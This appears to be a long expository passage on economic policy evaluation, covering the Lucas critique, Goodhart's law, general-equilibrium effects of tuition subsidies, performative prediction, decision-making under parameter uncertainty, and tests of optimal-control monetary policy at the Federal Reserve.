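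When the log is inadequate, economists look for natural experiments. Rawat mentions comparing people just above and just below an eligibility threshold, and using outside events that assign a policy almost at random. For interest rates, economists often measure how market rates change in the half hour around a central bank's announcement, when little other news is likely to arrive.

These methods address confounding, but their estimates apply to the kind of change that produced the data. A surprise quarter-point rate change shows how people respond to a small departure from a familiar policy. They may respond quite differently if the bank adopts an entirely new policy.

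### The Lucas critique

Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that a model's coefficients partly describe how people have adapted to existing policy, so changing the policy will change the coefficients. This argument, now known as the Lucas critique, was most famously applied to the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high.

A simple version of the relationship is

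*u* = *u*\* − 0.5(*p* − *e*)

where *u* is unemployment, *u*\* is its normal rate, *p* is inflation and *e* is the inflation people expect, all in per cent. In Lucas's account, sellers see the price of their own product before they learn what has happened to prices in general. When all prices rise faster than expected, each seller mistakes part of the rise for extra demand for its own product and produces more. If everyone expected the rise, nobody makes this mistake.

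Suppose *u*\* is 5 and inflation has fluctuated around 2% for decades, so people always expect 2%. Analysts who have no data on expectations will find that *u* = 6 − 0.5*p* fits the record. If the objective is low unemployment, an optimiser will recommend high inflation. Raising *p* to 6 cuts unemployment from 5% to 3%, as the model predicts. But once people come to expect 6% inflation (*e* = 6), unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%. If the government then returns inflation to 2% while people still expect 6%, unemployment rises to 7% until expectations adjust.

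The coefficient of 0.5 can also change. In Lucas's model, the effect of surprise inflation on output is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² measures how much prices in individual markets vary relative to one another, and σ² measures how much the general price level varies around what people expect. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half. If a more erratic policy triples σ², the fraction falls to a quarter, and each point of surprise inflation has half its former effect on output, because sellers learn that most price changes have little to do with demand for their own product.

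Good forecasts would not reveal the problem. Lucas observed that forecasters routinely corrected their equations for recent errors by adjusting the constant term. In this example, as expected inflation rises from 2% to 3% and then 4%, they would raise the constant from 6 to 6.5 and then 7. Their forecasts for the next quarter would stay accurate, but the model would still imply that more inflation reduces unemployment. Lucas concluded that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can evaluate a policy change.

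The error can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Economists had estimated how much an investment tax credit would raise the amount of equipment firms want, assuming that firms expected the credit to be permanent. A firm that expects the credit to end soon has an additional reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit available for an average of one year, after an average of five years without it, would have about 4.5 times the standard estimated effect. For a credit that came and went constantly, the ratio was about 7. His simple model assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he thought slower adjustment would probably make the 4.5 somewhat smaller.

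People sometimes adapt to a policy immediately. Lucas expected an openly temporary income tax surcharge to change spending habits at once, because people who know their income will recover have little reason to cut back. A model that treated the surcharge like any other loss of income would mispredict spending from the first quarter.

In the Phillips curve example, the return of unemployment to its earlier level is a mispredicted effect. The lasting 6% inflation is an omitted effect, because the government's objective included only unemployment.

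Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made a related point in 1975 about targets for the money supply. His law, as he stated it, is that an observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the more popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of its examples is a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. The popular version suggests that people are gaming a measure, which Goodhart's wording does not require. In the Phillips curve example, the regularity collapses even though workers and firms only want to forecast prices correctly.

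### Structural models and the size of the Lucas effect

Lucas proposed modelling how behaviour depends on policy. Conventional models forecast the next state of the economy with a rule whose coefficients, θ, stay fixed whatever the government does. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the government's policy rule. Economists call a model structural if its basic parameters, such as people's preferences and the available technology, are meant to stay the same when policy changes. In the Phillips curve example, a structural model would account for *e* eventually catching up with *p*. It would then forecast unemployment of *u*\* at any steady rate of inflation, and the optimiser would have no reason to choose 6%.

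Lucas thought that economists could forecast how people would respond to a well-understood rule, but not to a series of unannounced decisions. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond must tell them the rule. If a neural network chose tax rates in a way that no taxpayer could understand, people could not form accurate expectations about future taxes, and analysts would have little basis for predicting how they would behave.

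Economists could sometimes follow Lucas's advice without rebuilding their models. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes a way to simulate policies in an existing model while assuming that people forecast rationally. It uses the method to simulate different constant rates of money growth in models from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and from a joint project of the Federal Reserve, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania.

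A structural model may still be wrong about what stays constant. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports an objection by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's strategy is open to the Lucas critique. An economist who simulates a new rule usually treats the change as a complete surprise, but people who understand how governments behave would have given it some probability beforehand. Grossman's answer is to model the government's choices as well. That may improve forecasts, but if the model already explains which policy the government will choose, it is less clear what it means to recommend a different one.

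Economists dispute how much the Lucas effect matters in practice. Balke and Emery tested whether a single vector autoregression could describe the US economy both before 1980 and after 1982, and rejected that hypothesis. The change fits the Lucas critique, since the Federal Reserve may have begun to fight inflation harder. But they also suggest that large inflationary shocks may simply have been less frequent after 1982. Keynesian economists, whose models were Lucas's main target, tested whether policy changes had altered behaviour in the 1970s, and generally found other explanations for the simultaneous high inflation and high unemployment.

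Larger policy changes should also shift a model's coefficients more. In Lucas's model, if σ² and τ² start out equal, a 10% rise in σ² lowers the effect of surprise inflation by only about 5%, compared with 50% when σ² triples. Coefficients that barely changed during past reforms may therefore change a lot after a larger one. Optimisers are exposed to this problem because they tend to recommend settings that no government has tried, as with the city's 40-cent fuel tax. A neural network trained on a few years of household records, like the one in Mi and colleagues' simulated economy, has learned how people respond under the policies of those years.

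### General-equilibrium effects

Even a correct estimate of how each person responds can mislead when a policy reaches millions of people. A general-equilibrium effect works through prices, wages or competition, so it reaches people the intervention did not target. A partial-equilibrium estimate holds prices and wages fixed, so it misses the effects that work through them.

Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, compared the two for a subsidy to college tuition. They built a model, matched to US data from the mid-1980s, of people who choose whether to attend college, then work, learn on the job and save. In the model, college and high-school graduates supply different skills, and the wage for each skill falls as that skill becomes more plentiful. They simulated a $500 increase in the tuition subsidy, paid for by a proportional tax.

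In the model, the extra subsidy raises college enrolment by 5.3% if wages are held fixed, but by 0.46% if wages can adjust. Out of 100,000 young people, about 44,700 attend college without the extra subsidy, so the first estimate adds about 2,370 students. The second adds about 210, because about 240 people join and 30 leave.

The difference arises because having more graduates lowers graduate wages, which makes college less attractive. To see how strong this feedback must be, suppose enrolment rises by *x*%, and each 1% rise reduces the reward for attending enough to put off *b*% of students. Then *x* = 5.3 − *bx*, so *x* = 5.3/(1 + *b*). For *x* to be 0.46, *b* must be about 10.5. Heckman and colleagues' model is much more detailed, and the tax also contributes to the difference.

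A randomised trial would not have avoided the error. If a researcher gave $500 to a thousand randomly chosen students, too few of them would graduate to affect national wages, so the trial's result would be close to the first estimate. That result could be accurate for those students and still overstate the effect of a national programme by a factor of eleven.

The general-equilibrium model also includes people who never receive the subsidy. Heckman and colleagues simulated a much larger subsidy of $5,000 to make these effects easier to see. The table shows how the value of lifetime earnings changes for each group, in 1995 dollars. Each column adds one effect to those in the column before it.

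| College attendance | Share of people | Through wages | With higher taxes | With tuition subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never attend | 52.8% | +$9,512 | −$24 | −$24 |
| Attend because of the policy | 2.5% | −$4,231 | −$13,446 | +$1,529 |
| Leave college because of the policy | 0.3% | −$46,711 | −$57,139 | −$53,019 |
| Attend either way | 44.4% | −$7,654 | −$18,204 | +$420 |

People who never go to college earn more because their skills become scarcer, but the higher taxes slightly outweigh the gain. Those who would have gone anyway face more competition for graduate jobs and higher taxes, and the subsidy slightly more than makes up for both. A small group gives up college and loses a great deal of income, but their overall loss is only $879 once the model also counts the personal costs of college that they avoid.

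Many evaluations compare people who changed their behaviour with people who did not, on the assumption that the policy did not affect the second group. In this model, everybody's wages and taxes change, so there is no unaffected group.

These results come from simulations and depend on what students foresee. When the model's students anticipate the fall in graduate wages, enrolment rises very little even in the short run. When they ignore it, the short-run rise is much closer to the partial-equilibrium estimate. The gap between the long-run estimates persisted under several changes to the model's parameters and under different tax schedules. *General Equilibrium Cost Benefit Analysis of Education and Tax Policies* (1999), a follow-up by the same three economists, again found that conventional methods overestimate the response to tuition by a factor of about ten. Both results come from the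 same modelling approach, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Direct evidence of effects on outsiders has to come from other studies, such as trials that measured whether helping some job seekers displaced others.

General-equilibrium effects can produce all three kinds of unforeseen effect. A partial-equilibrium model mispredicts enrolment, and it also omits the effect on existing graduates' wages if it has no variable for those wages. A model like Heckman and colleagues' forecasts the losses of the 0.3% who leave college, but an official who reads only the enrolment figure will not notice those losses.

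### Performative prediction

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, even when no one intends to change policy. If a navigation app sends every driver to the fastest road, that road may become congested. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and provide a mathematical framework for them in *Performative Prediction*.

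Let θ be a model's parameters and *D*(θ) the distribution of data that results when someone uses that model to make decisions. The loss ℓ(*Z*; θ) measures the model's error on a data point *Z*. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it brings about, *D*(θ), so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model and a stable model can be different. An analyst checks stability by holding the data at *D*(θ) and looking for a better model, but has to let the data change with every model considered when checking optimality.

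Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for a hypothetical lender with two groups of customers. Without forecasts, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would pay late. The lender forecasts a rate of 50% + θ for the first group and 50% − θ for the second, and charges more to customers it expects to pay late. This pricing moves each group's true rate a quarter of θ further from 50%.

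The first model has θ = 20 points, to match the original data. Once the lender uses it, the first group's late-payment rate rises from 70% to 75%. Retraining gives θ = 25, and the rate rises to 76.25%. With further rounds, θ approaches the stable point of 26.7, where the forecast and the true rate are both 76.7%.

The optimal point is θ = 40, where the lender forecasts that 90% of the first group will pay late and 80% do. The average squared error is still lower than at the stable point (0.170 compared with 0.179), because customers whose behaviour is closer to certain are easier to predict. The optimal model lowers its error partly by causing more late payments in the first group and fewer in the second. The extra late payments are an omitted effect, because the objective includes only forecasting error.

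Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining settles down. It uses three numbers:

- ε is the model's influence on the data. When the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of data moves by at most ε, measured by how far probability has to shift on average to turn one distribution into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β for each unit change in the parameters or the data.
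- γ is the strength of the loss function's upward curve. A larger γ means a more sharply defined minimum.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model. Each round multiplies the distance from that point by at most εβ/γ, so if this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. The proof shows that retraining moves any two models closer together because, after allowing for the shape of the loss, the data they produce differ less than the models do.

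When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Traffic could behave like this if drivers avoided any road with a forecast jam and crowded onto any road without one. The retrained forecast then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. Perdomo and colleagues also show that each assumption matters, because retraining can fail if the loss is not smooth, or if it is convex but does not curve upwards strongly enough.

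Governments can get into a similar loop. Suppose the government in the Phillips curve example wants to keep unemployment at 3% and re-estimates its equation each time expectations catch up. The first equation implies that this requires 6% inflation. Once people expect 6%, the new equation is *u* = 8 − 0.5*p*, which implies 10%. The next one implies 14%. Each equation fits the latest data, but inflation keeps rising by 4 points a round and the government never reaches a stable policy.

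Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines the data's response in terms of the model's predictions rather than its parameters. This suits neural networks, where very different parameters can give the same predictions.

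Both papers look for stable points, but a stable point may not be a good outcome even for the forecaster. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* is the most that the loss can change when the data change by one unit. This guarantee is useful when a model has little influence on the data, but weak when the model guides policy for a whole economy, because ε may then be large.

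Finding the optimal point is harder, because the operator has to know how people would respond to models it has never deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that if the operator can simulate these responses accurately, it can retrain many times without affecting anyone. Otherwise it has to learn from real deployments. An accurate simulation requires the kind of structural knowledge that Lucas asked for, so performative prediction does not remove the need for that knowledge.

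Models usually mispredict performative effects because their forecasts describe data from before they were used. These effects can also reintroduce confounding. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students may not graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, those students graduate. A model retrained on the new records, without a variable for the help, could wrongly classify similar students as not at risk, and the school might then stop helping them. Recording who received help would let analysts look for this error, but they would also need data on some similar students who did not receive it.

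## Control theory and its tests on central-bank models

Control theory is the study of how to steer a system over time when the effects of interventions are delayed or uncertain. Economists have long applied it to interest rates. They can use it to calculate exactly how much a policymaker should hold back when an intervention's effects are uncertain. Central-bank economists have also tested how optimised policies perform when the model behind them is wrong.

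### How uncertainty changes the size of an intervention

Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 2 points, and each one-point rise in its interest rate lowers inflation by *b* points. If the bank knows that *b* is 1, it should raise the rate by 2 points. If its loss is the squared distance from the target, it should do the same when it is unsure only about outside events, such as next year's oil price, because those events add the same expected loss whatever rate the bank sets. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty*, academic studies often assume that policymakers act as if they were certain, which is justified only if their uncertainty takes one particular form.

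Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied uncertainty about the effect of the lever itself. Let *b* have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. If the bank raises the rate by *x* points, its expected loss is

(2 − *x*)² + σ²*x*²

The first term is the expected miss, and the second is the uncertainty that the rate rise adds. Their sum is smallest at *x* = 2/(1 + σ²). With σ = 0.5, the best rise is 2/1.25 = 1.6 points, or 80% of the rise that would be best if its effect were certain. Inflation then stays 0.4 points above target on average, but the expected loss falls from 1.00 to 0.80.

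Suppose the rate rise also affects the health of banks, and nobody knows in which direction. Each point of the rise changes bank health by an amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bank health starts at its best level, so any change does harm, and the central bank weights it equally with inflation. This adds *x*² to the expected loss, and the best rise drops to 2/2.25 = 0.89 points, or 44% of the full 2-point rise. The full rise has an expected loss of 5, compared with 4 for doing nothing. A policy that is ideal for the stated objective can therefore be worse than doing nothing, even if its side effect is zero on average.

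Many small side effects can matter as much as one large one. Ten of them, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, add 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 to the denominator and reduce the dose to 1/2.15, or 47%. An operator can use this formula without knowing the direction of any side effect, but needs a rough idea of how many there are and how large they may be.

Brainard's calculation covers a single decision. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends it to a sequence of decisions and finds that gradual adjustment is best. In the simplest case, the operator moves the lever a fixed fraction of the remaining distance each period. Moving gradually also lets the operator see some of the effects before going further.

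### When uncertainty calls for stronger action

Brainard's advice applies when acting adds uncertainty, but waiting can also add it. Suppose the central bank knows exactly how a rate rise affects inflation but not how long inflation lasts. Raising the rate by *x* points leaves inflation 2 − *x* points above target this year, and a fraction ρ of that excess carries over to next year. The bank's loss is the sum of the squared excess in both years, plus *x*² for the harm to employment.

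If ρ is certain to be 0.5, the best rise is 1.11 points, or 56% of the rise that would remove the excess at once. If ρ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best rise is 1.2 points (60%), and with a standard deviation of 1 it is 1.38 points (69%). Uncertainty about ρ multiplies whatever inflation the bank leaves in place, so the bank can reduce the effect of that uncertainty by leaving less inflation.

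Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that in a dynamic model of an economy, uncertainty about the persistence of inflation could make a stronger response optimal, while uncertainty about the other parameters weakened the response. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces the result to work by Roger Craine in 1979 and lists later confirmations in more complex models. Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) applied this result to the euro area in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*. They estimated a model and concluded that high uncertainty about how wages, profits and prices behave calls for earlier increases in interest rates.

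All these calculations need a probability for each possible value of the unknown quantity, but robust control, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed for economics, needs only a range. Analysts start with a reference model, consider every model within a chosen distance of it, and pick the policy whose worst result across those models is least bad.

This method does not always favour caution either. If *b* could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, the full 2-point rise has the smallest worst-case miss, 1 point in either direction. Brainard's 1.6-point rise would miss by 1.2 points if *b* were 0.5. But if each point on the rate could also move the health of banks by up to 1 in either direction, the rise with the best worst case is only 0.8 points, or 40% of the full rise, close to the 44% from Brainard's method.

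The guarantee covers only the models in the chosen range. If *b* were actually 0.2, or the rate affected something that none of the models included, the guarantee would not hold. Orphanides and Williams (2008), in *Learning, Expectations Formation, and the Pitfalls of Optimal Control Monetary Policy*, consider robust control best suited to fairly modest departures from the reference model. They also think central banks in practice lack a reference model as good as the method requires.

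### An optimal policy in an economy where people learn

Orphanides and Williams tested optimal control, which uses a model of how the economy changes over time to compute the path of a policy instrument that minimises a loss function. They examined how well such a policy would perform if the model was right about everything except how people form expectations.

They estimated two equations from US data for 1968 to 2004, using surveys of professional forecasters to measure expectations. In words, the equations are:

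unemployment = 0.5 × expected unemployment + 0.5 × last quarter's unemployment + 0.056 × (real interest rate − its natural rate) + shock

inflation = 0.5 × expected inflation + 0.5 × last quarter's inflation − 0.294 × (unemployment − its natural rate) + shock

Expectations are for the next quarter, the real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation, and the natural rate of unemployment is the rate at which unemployment pushes inflation neither up nor down. Expectations matter so much because, in the second equation, a one-point rise in expected inflation raises actual inflation by half a point at once. To offset that in the same quarter, unemployment would have to be 0.5/0.294 = 1.7 points higher.

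The central bank sets the interest rate to minimise

*L* = Var(inflation − target) + 4 × Var(unemployment − natural rate) + Var(change in interest rate)

where Var is the variance. Unemployment varies less than output, so a weight of 4 on unemployment is roughly the same as equal weights on inflation and output.

Orphanides and Williams first computed the optimal policy under rational expectations, meaning everyone knows the model and the policy and forecasts accordingly. After a shock that raises inflation by 1.3 points, this policy raises the interest rate by only about 0.3 points. This is enough because people know the bank will later push inflation below target for a while. They therefore expect inflation to fall, which helps bring it down.

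They then replaced these well-informed people with people who have to learn. Each quarter, households and firms forecast with a vector autoregression on the past three quarters of inflation, unemployment and interest rates, and re-estimate it with the new data. A parameter κ sets how quickly they discount old data. At the benchmark value of 0.02, data from ten years ago count about 45% as much as the latest figures, and the average age of the data is about the same as in an ordinary regression on 25 years of records. These people forecast quite well, with a typical error of 1.43 points for the next quarter's inflation, compared with 1.35 when nobody had to learn.

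For each policy, Orphanides and Williams simulated 44,000 quarters and discarded the first 4,000, leaving 10,000 years of data. The table shows the average loss, where lower is better. "No learning" means rational expectations.

| κ | Optimal policy | Optimal policy with altered weights | Level rule | Change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no learning) | 6.65 | 6.65 | 6.97 | 7.43 |
| 0.01 | 8.63 | 8.20 | 8.17 | 8.97 |
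| 0.02 | 13.39 | 10.23 | 9.78 | 10.66 |
| 0.03 | 17.45 | 12.54 | 11.83 | 12.87 |

At the benchmark rate of learning, the optimal policy's loss doubled. Most of the increase came from inflation, whose standard deviation rose from 1.84 to 2.75 points. When inflation stayed high after a shock and the bank responded little, people began to forecast high inflation, and their forecasts kept it high. The small rate rise, though it looked cautious, was safe only if the bank was right about what people expected.

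The model behind this optimal policy already addressed the main objection of the Lucas critique, because expectations in the model change with policy. The policy failed because the model assumed that people understood the new policy immediately.

### Why simpler rules and altered weights did better

Each rule in the table has only two coefficients. Under the level rule, the bank starts from last quarter's interest rate, adds 1.05 points for each point by which forecast inflation exceeds its target, and subtracts 1.39 points for each point by which unemployment exceeds its natural rate. Under the change rule, the bank adds 1.74 points for each point of excess forecast inflation and subtracts 1.19 points for each point by which unemployment has just risen. Orphanides and Williams chose these coefficients under rational expectations too, so they were not tuned for learning.

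Suppose inflation and its forecast stay one point above target for a year, while unemployment stays at its natural rate. The level rule raises the interest rate by 4 × 1.05 = 4.2 points over the four quarters, and the change rule raises it by 7.0. The formula for the optimal policy, which uses three past values each of inflation, unemployment and the interest rate, raises it by about 1.0 point. That only matches the rise in inflation, so borrowing is no more expensive in real terms. Under either simple rule, the rate keeps rising while forecast inflation is above target, so people who learn from experience see inflation return to target and keep expecting it to.

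The other remedy was to keep the optimiser and change its loss function. Orphanides and Williams looked for the weights that gave the lowest true loss when people learn. At κ = 0.02, the best weights were 1.2 on unemployment instead of 4, and 0.2 on interest-rate changes instead of 1. The resulting policy responds about twice as strongly to inflation. The standard deviation of unemployment fell from 0.92 to 0.83 points despite its lower weight, but interest rates varied more.

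Here a deliberately wrong objective compensated for an error in the model. But the researchers found the objective's weights by testing them in the economy with learning. An operator that didn't know how its model was wrong would not know which weights to change, or by how much.

When the model is right, the simple rules perform only slightly worse than the optimal policy. Under rational expectations, the level rule's loss is 5% higher than the optimal policy's. At the benchmark rate of learning, the optimal policy's loss is 37% higher than the level rule's. If those were the only two possibilities, a bank minimizing expected loss should choose the level rule if it thought the chance of learning was above about 8%.

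Orphanides and Williams objected to optimising policy directly for an economy in which people learn, because this would require knowing how people really learn and because the computation was too demanding for the models that central banks use. Reinforcement learning may make the computation easier, but it doesn't tell policymakers how people learn.

The size of the damage depends on how people forecast. When they used one past quarter instead of three, the optimal policy's loss rose 34%, from 8.27 without learning to 11.06 with learning at the benchmark rate. The level rule still did better, with a loss of 8.53. Its performance changed little when the central bank misjudged people's inflation forecasts by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

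A simple rule is not necessarily robust. In *The Science of Monetary Policy*, Eusepi and Preston (2016) review research on economies in which people learn, and warn that simple rules based on expected inflation can make an economy unstable. They recommend forms of price-level targeting, in which a central bank makes up for a period of high inflation with a later period of low inflation. The change rule is closely related to such a policy, which may partly explain why it worked even though it responds to forecasts.

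The test is also narrow, because the simulated economy has only three variables and all of them are in the loss function. All of the damage therefore comes from mispredicted effects on those variables. The simulations could not have revealed an effect on rents or bank failures. They also do not show that an optimal policy from a much larger model would be equally fragile.

### The 1960s and 1970s with a different policy

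Orphanides and Williams later asked, in *Monetary Policy Mistakes and the Evolution of Inflation Expectations* (2013), whether optimal control would have prevented the high US inflation of the 1970s. They used the same model, with a natural rate of unemployment that changes over time. They calculated from historical data the shocks the model needed to reproduce what happened after 1966, then reran it with those shocks and a different interest-rate policy.

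The Federal Reserve did not use optimal control in those years. Its staff completed a first large project on the method in the mid-1970s, but the project never became part of policymaking. The simulations therefore show what the method might have recommended given what officials knew at the time.

Officials' beliefs about the natural rate of unemployment turned out to be crucial. In the 1960s, government economists put it at about 4%, and some thought it could be lower. Later estimates put it at roughly 6% early in the simulation. From 1965 to 1979, the estimates available at the time differed from later ones by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Officials also gave high priority to full employment, which Orphanides and Williams represent with a weight of 16 on unemployment in the loss function.

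The table shows the results for 1966 to 1979. The middle columns give the typical distance, in percentage points, of inflation from 2% and of unemployment from its natural rate.

| Policy | Inflation miss | Unemployment miss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual history | 4.2 | 1.5 | 56.5 |
| Optimal policy, natural rate known | 1.5 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Optimal policy, estimates of the time | 4.7 | 1.1 | 43.4 |
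| Optimal policy with no weight on unemployment, estimates of the time | 2.3 | 1.0 | 20.3 |
| Change rule | 1.5 | 0.9 | 17.4 |

With the correct natural rate of unemployment, the optimal policy would have kept inflation under control despite the oil shocks. With the estimates available at the time, inflation would have been slightly worse than it actually was. Suppose unemployment is at its natural rate of 5%, but the central bank believes the natural rate is 4%. The bank then thinks unemployment is one point too high, and the optimal formula sets the interest rate about one point too low in the first quarter. The error grows in later quarters because each quarter's rate depends on earlier ones. By the time of the oil shocks, people in the simulation had stopped expecting inflation to return to 2%.

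The change rule avoids this mistake because it uses the latest change in unemployment, so the bank does not need to know the natural rate. Improving the estimate of the natural rate helped less than using the change rule. When the simulated bank used a standard statistical filter to update its estimate from inflation surprises, the optimal policy's loss was 31.2, compared with 17.4 for the change rule.

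The Federal Reserve's staff made a similar error in May 1975, when they told policymakers that simulations with their econometric model suggested much faster growth would have no significant effect on inflation. Inflation did fall from its peak of about 10% that year, but it never got below 5% before rising again. Orphanides and Williams do not establish how much the staff's forecast influenced policymakers' decisions.

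The counterfactual is not independent confirmation of the earlier test's result, because it comes from the same researchers and nearly the same model. The change rule's coefficients also come from a model estimated on data up to 2004, which nobody had in 1966. In every simulation, people's expectations fit the new policy from the start, but a real central bank would have had to earn that trust.

### Optimal paths at the Federal Reserve

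By 2012, Federal Reserve staff regularly gave policymakers optimal-control paths computed with FRB/US, their large model of the US economy, along with the recommendations of simple rules. Janet Yellen, then vice chair, described her own use of these paths in two speeches that year.

In April 2012, when the interest rate was close to zero and unemployment was above 8%, *The Economic Outlook and Monetary Policy* (Yellen, 2012) started with an illustrative outlook in which the rate stayed near zero until late 2014. The optimal path for that outlook kept the rate there until late 2015, which made unemployment fall notably faster in the model. A well-known simple rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 called for the first increase in early 2013. A 1999 version that responds twice as strongly to weak output called for it in early 2015. The recommended dates therefore differed by nearly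 three years for the same forecast.

Yellen treated optimal control as one guide among several. She said it would be "imprudent to place too much weight" on its recommendations, because they depend on one model and on assumptions that may be quite unrealistic. Seven months later, in *Revolution and Evolution in Central Bank Communications* (2012), she presented a new optimal path that kept the rate near zero until early 2016, about two quarters longer than financial firms expected. In the same speech, she said she would "never advocate turning over monetary policy to a computer".

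She also explained why simple rules were a poor guide at the time. The version she used in November sets the interest rate at

2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2 × (6 − unemployment)

With inflation of 1.5% and unemployment of 8%, the rule gives 2 + 1.5 − 0.25 − 4 = −0.75%. Central banks find it hard to set rates much below zero (the zero lower bound), so actual policy was tighter than the rule implied. The rule does not make up for this later. Under an optimal policy, the central bank can do so by promising to keep the rate low even after the economy has recovered, which lowers long-term interest rates immediately. In Yellen's simulation, the simple rule kept unemployment high for longer without bringing inflation measurably closer to 2%.

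The tests by Orphanides and Williams did not include this advantage of optimal control, since their comparison of rules had no zero lower bound. But how much the promise helps depends on whether people understand and believe it. Yellen's simulations assumed that they would, and her optimal policy could lose much of its advantage if people instead judged the central bank by its past behaviour, as they do in the economy with learning.

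### How sensitive the optimal path was

Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014), in *Optimal-Control Monetary Policy in the FRB/US Model*, examined how much these paths changed with the assumptions behind them. The three Federal Reserve economists minimised a loss equal to the sum, over 20 years, of squared deviations of inflation from 2%, squared deviations of unemployment from its normal rate, and squared changes in the interest rate. They gave each term a weight of 1 and discounted future losses by 1% per quarter.

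For late 2012, the interest rate rose three quarters later on the optimal path than in the baseline, which followed Federal Reserve policymakers' projections. Brayton and colleagues then changed one element at a time.

| Change to the late-2012 calculation | Effect on the optimal path |
|---|---|
| Weight on unemployment raised to 10 | First increase three quarters later |
| Weight on inflation raised to 10 | Somewhat higher interest rates |
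| Weight on interest-rate changes cut to 0.1 | First increase three quarters later, then a faster rise |
| 2014 version of FRB/US | Slower rise |
| Outlook with a faster fall in unemployment | Earlier first increase, then higher rates for several years |

Some of these changes are reasonable, since a good policy should raise rates sooner if unemployment is going to fall faster. The sensitivity to weights and model version is more troubling for an operator, because the staff had no firm way to choose the weights and had revised the model's wage and price equations within two years. In the 2014 version, inflation responded less to unemployment, so the optimiser could push unemployment lower before the penalty for inflation became large.

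When the weight on interest-rate changes fell to 0.1, the interest-rate path changed a great deal, but unemployment and inflation hardly did. Several different paths were therefore almost equally good by the model's measure, and the exact date of the first rate increase carried little information. An operator who saw only the best path would not know this. If the paths also differed in their side effects, the operator could choose among them on that basis with little loss in the objective.

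By late 2014, with a new outlook and the new model, the interest rate rose earlier on the optimal path than on the baseline, the reverse of the result two years before. But when the weight on interest-rate changes was 0.1, the first increase came in the same quarter on both paths.

The new calculation also left out the promise in the old one. The 2012 path worked partly because people expected the Federal Reserve to accept inflation above 2% and unusually low unemployment later in the decade. Brayton and colleagues note that policymakers who recalculated in 2016 would not want to follow through. A central bank can change its plan when the economy changes and still benefit from making promises, but it loses that benefit if it abandons the plan because the promise has become inconvenient. The public may find it hard to tell which has happened, especially if only the central bank can run the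 calculation behind the plan.

The charts in Yellen's speeches and in the staff note cover interest rates, unemployment and inflation. FRB/US also forecasts home building, share prices and the value of the dollar, but none of these has its own weight in the loss function. The charts would not have shown side effects on these, or on anything outside the model.

Yellen did discuss one possible side effect of this kind, that the Federal Reserve's large bond purchases at the time might disrupt financial markets. FRB/US could in principle have chosen the purchases and the interest rate together, but she explained that the result would have been highly sensitive to assumptions about poorly defined harms such as this disruption. Her simulations therefore kept the purchases fixed and optimised only the interest rate, which left policymakers to weigh the risk to markets for themselves.

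## Experiments in simulated economies with learned policymakers

In the central-bank tests, researchers specified how people form expectations and then computed a policy. In a newer kind of experiment, simulated people learn by trial and error how to do well under a policy, while a simulated government, called the planner, learns which policy scores best on its objective. The simulated people can develop responses that nobody wrote into the model, including ways to avoid a tax.

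### How a planner and its taxpayers learn together

Suppose a worker earns 10 coins an hour, and the effort of working *h* hours is equivalent to losing *h*²/2 coins. If the tax rate is τ, the worker does best by working 10(1 − τ) hours. The planner's objective is to collect as much revenue as possible for poorer households.

| Tax rate | Revenue if the worker still works 10 hours | Revenue once the worker adapts | Worker's pay after tax and effort |
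|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 32 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 80 | 16 | 2 |

A planner that learns faster than the worker sees only the revenue in the second column, so it moves towards a rate of 100%. The worker then learns to do nothing. After that, every tax rate raises zero revenue, and the planner has no evidence that a lower rate would be better until the worker happens to try working again. A planner that waits for the worker to adapt finds the best rate, 50%. (The last column is outside the planner's objective. This planner would be indifferent between 20% and 80%, although the worker is far better off at 20%.)

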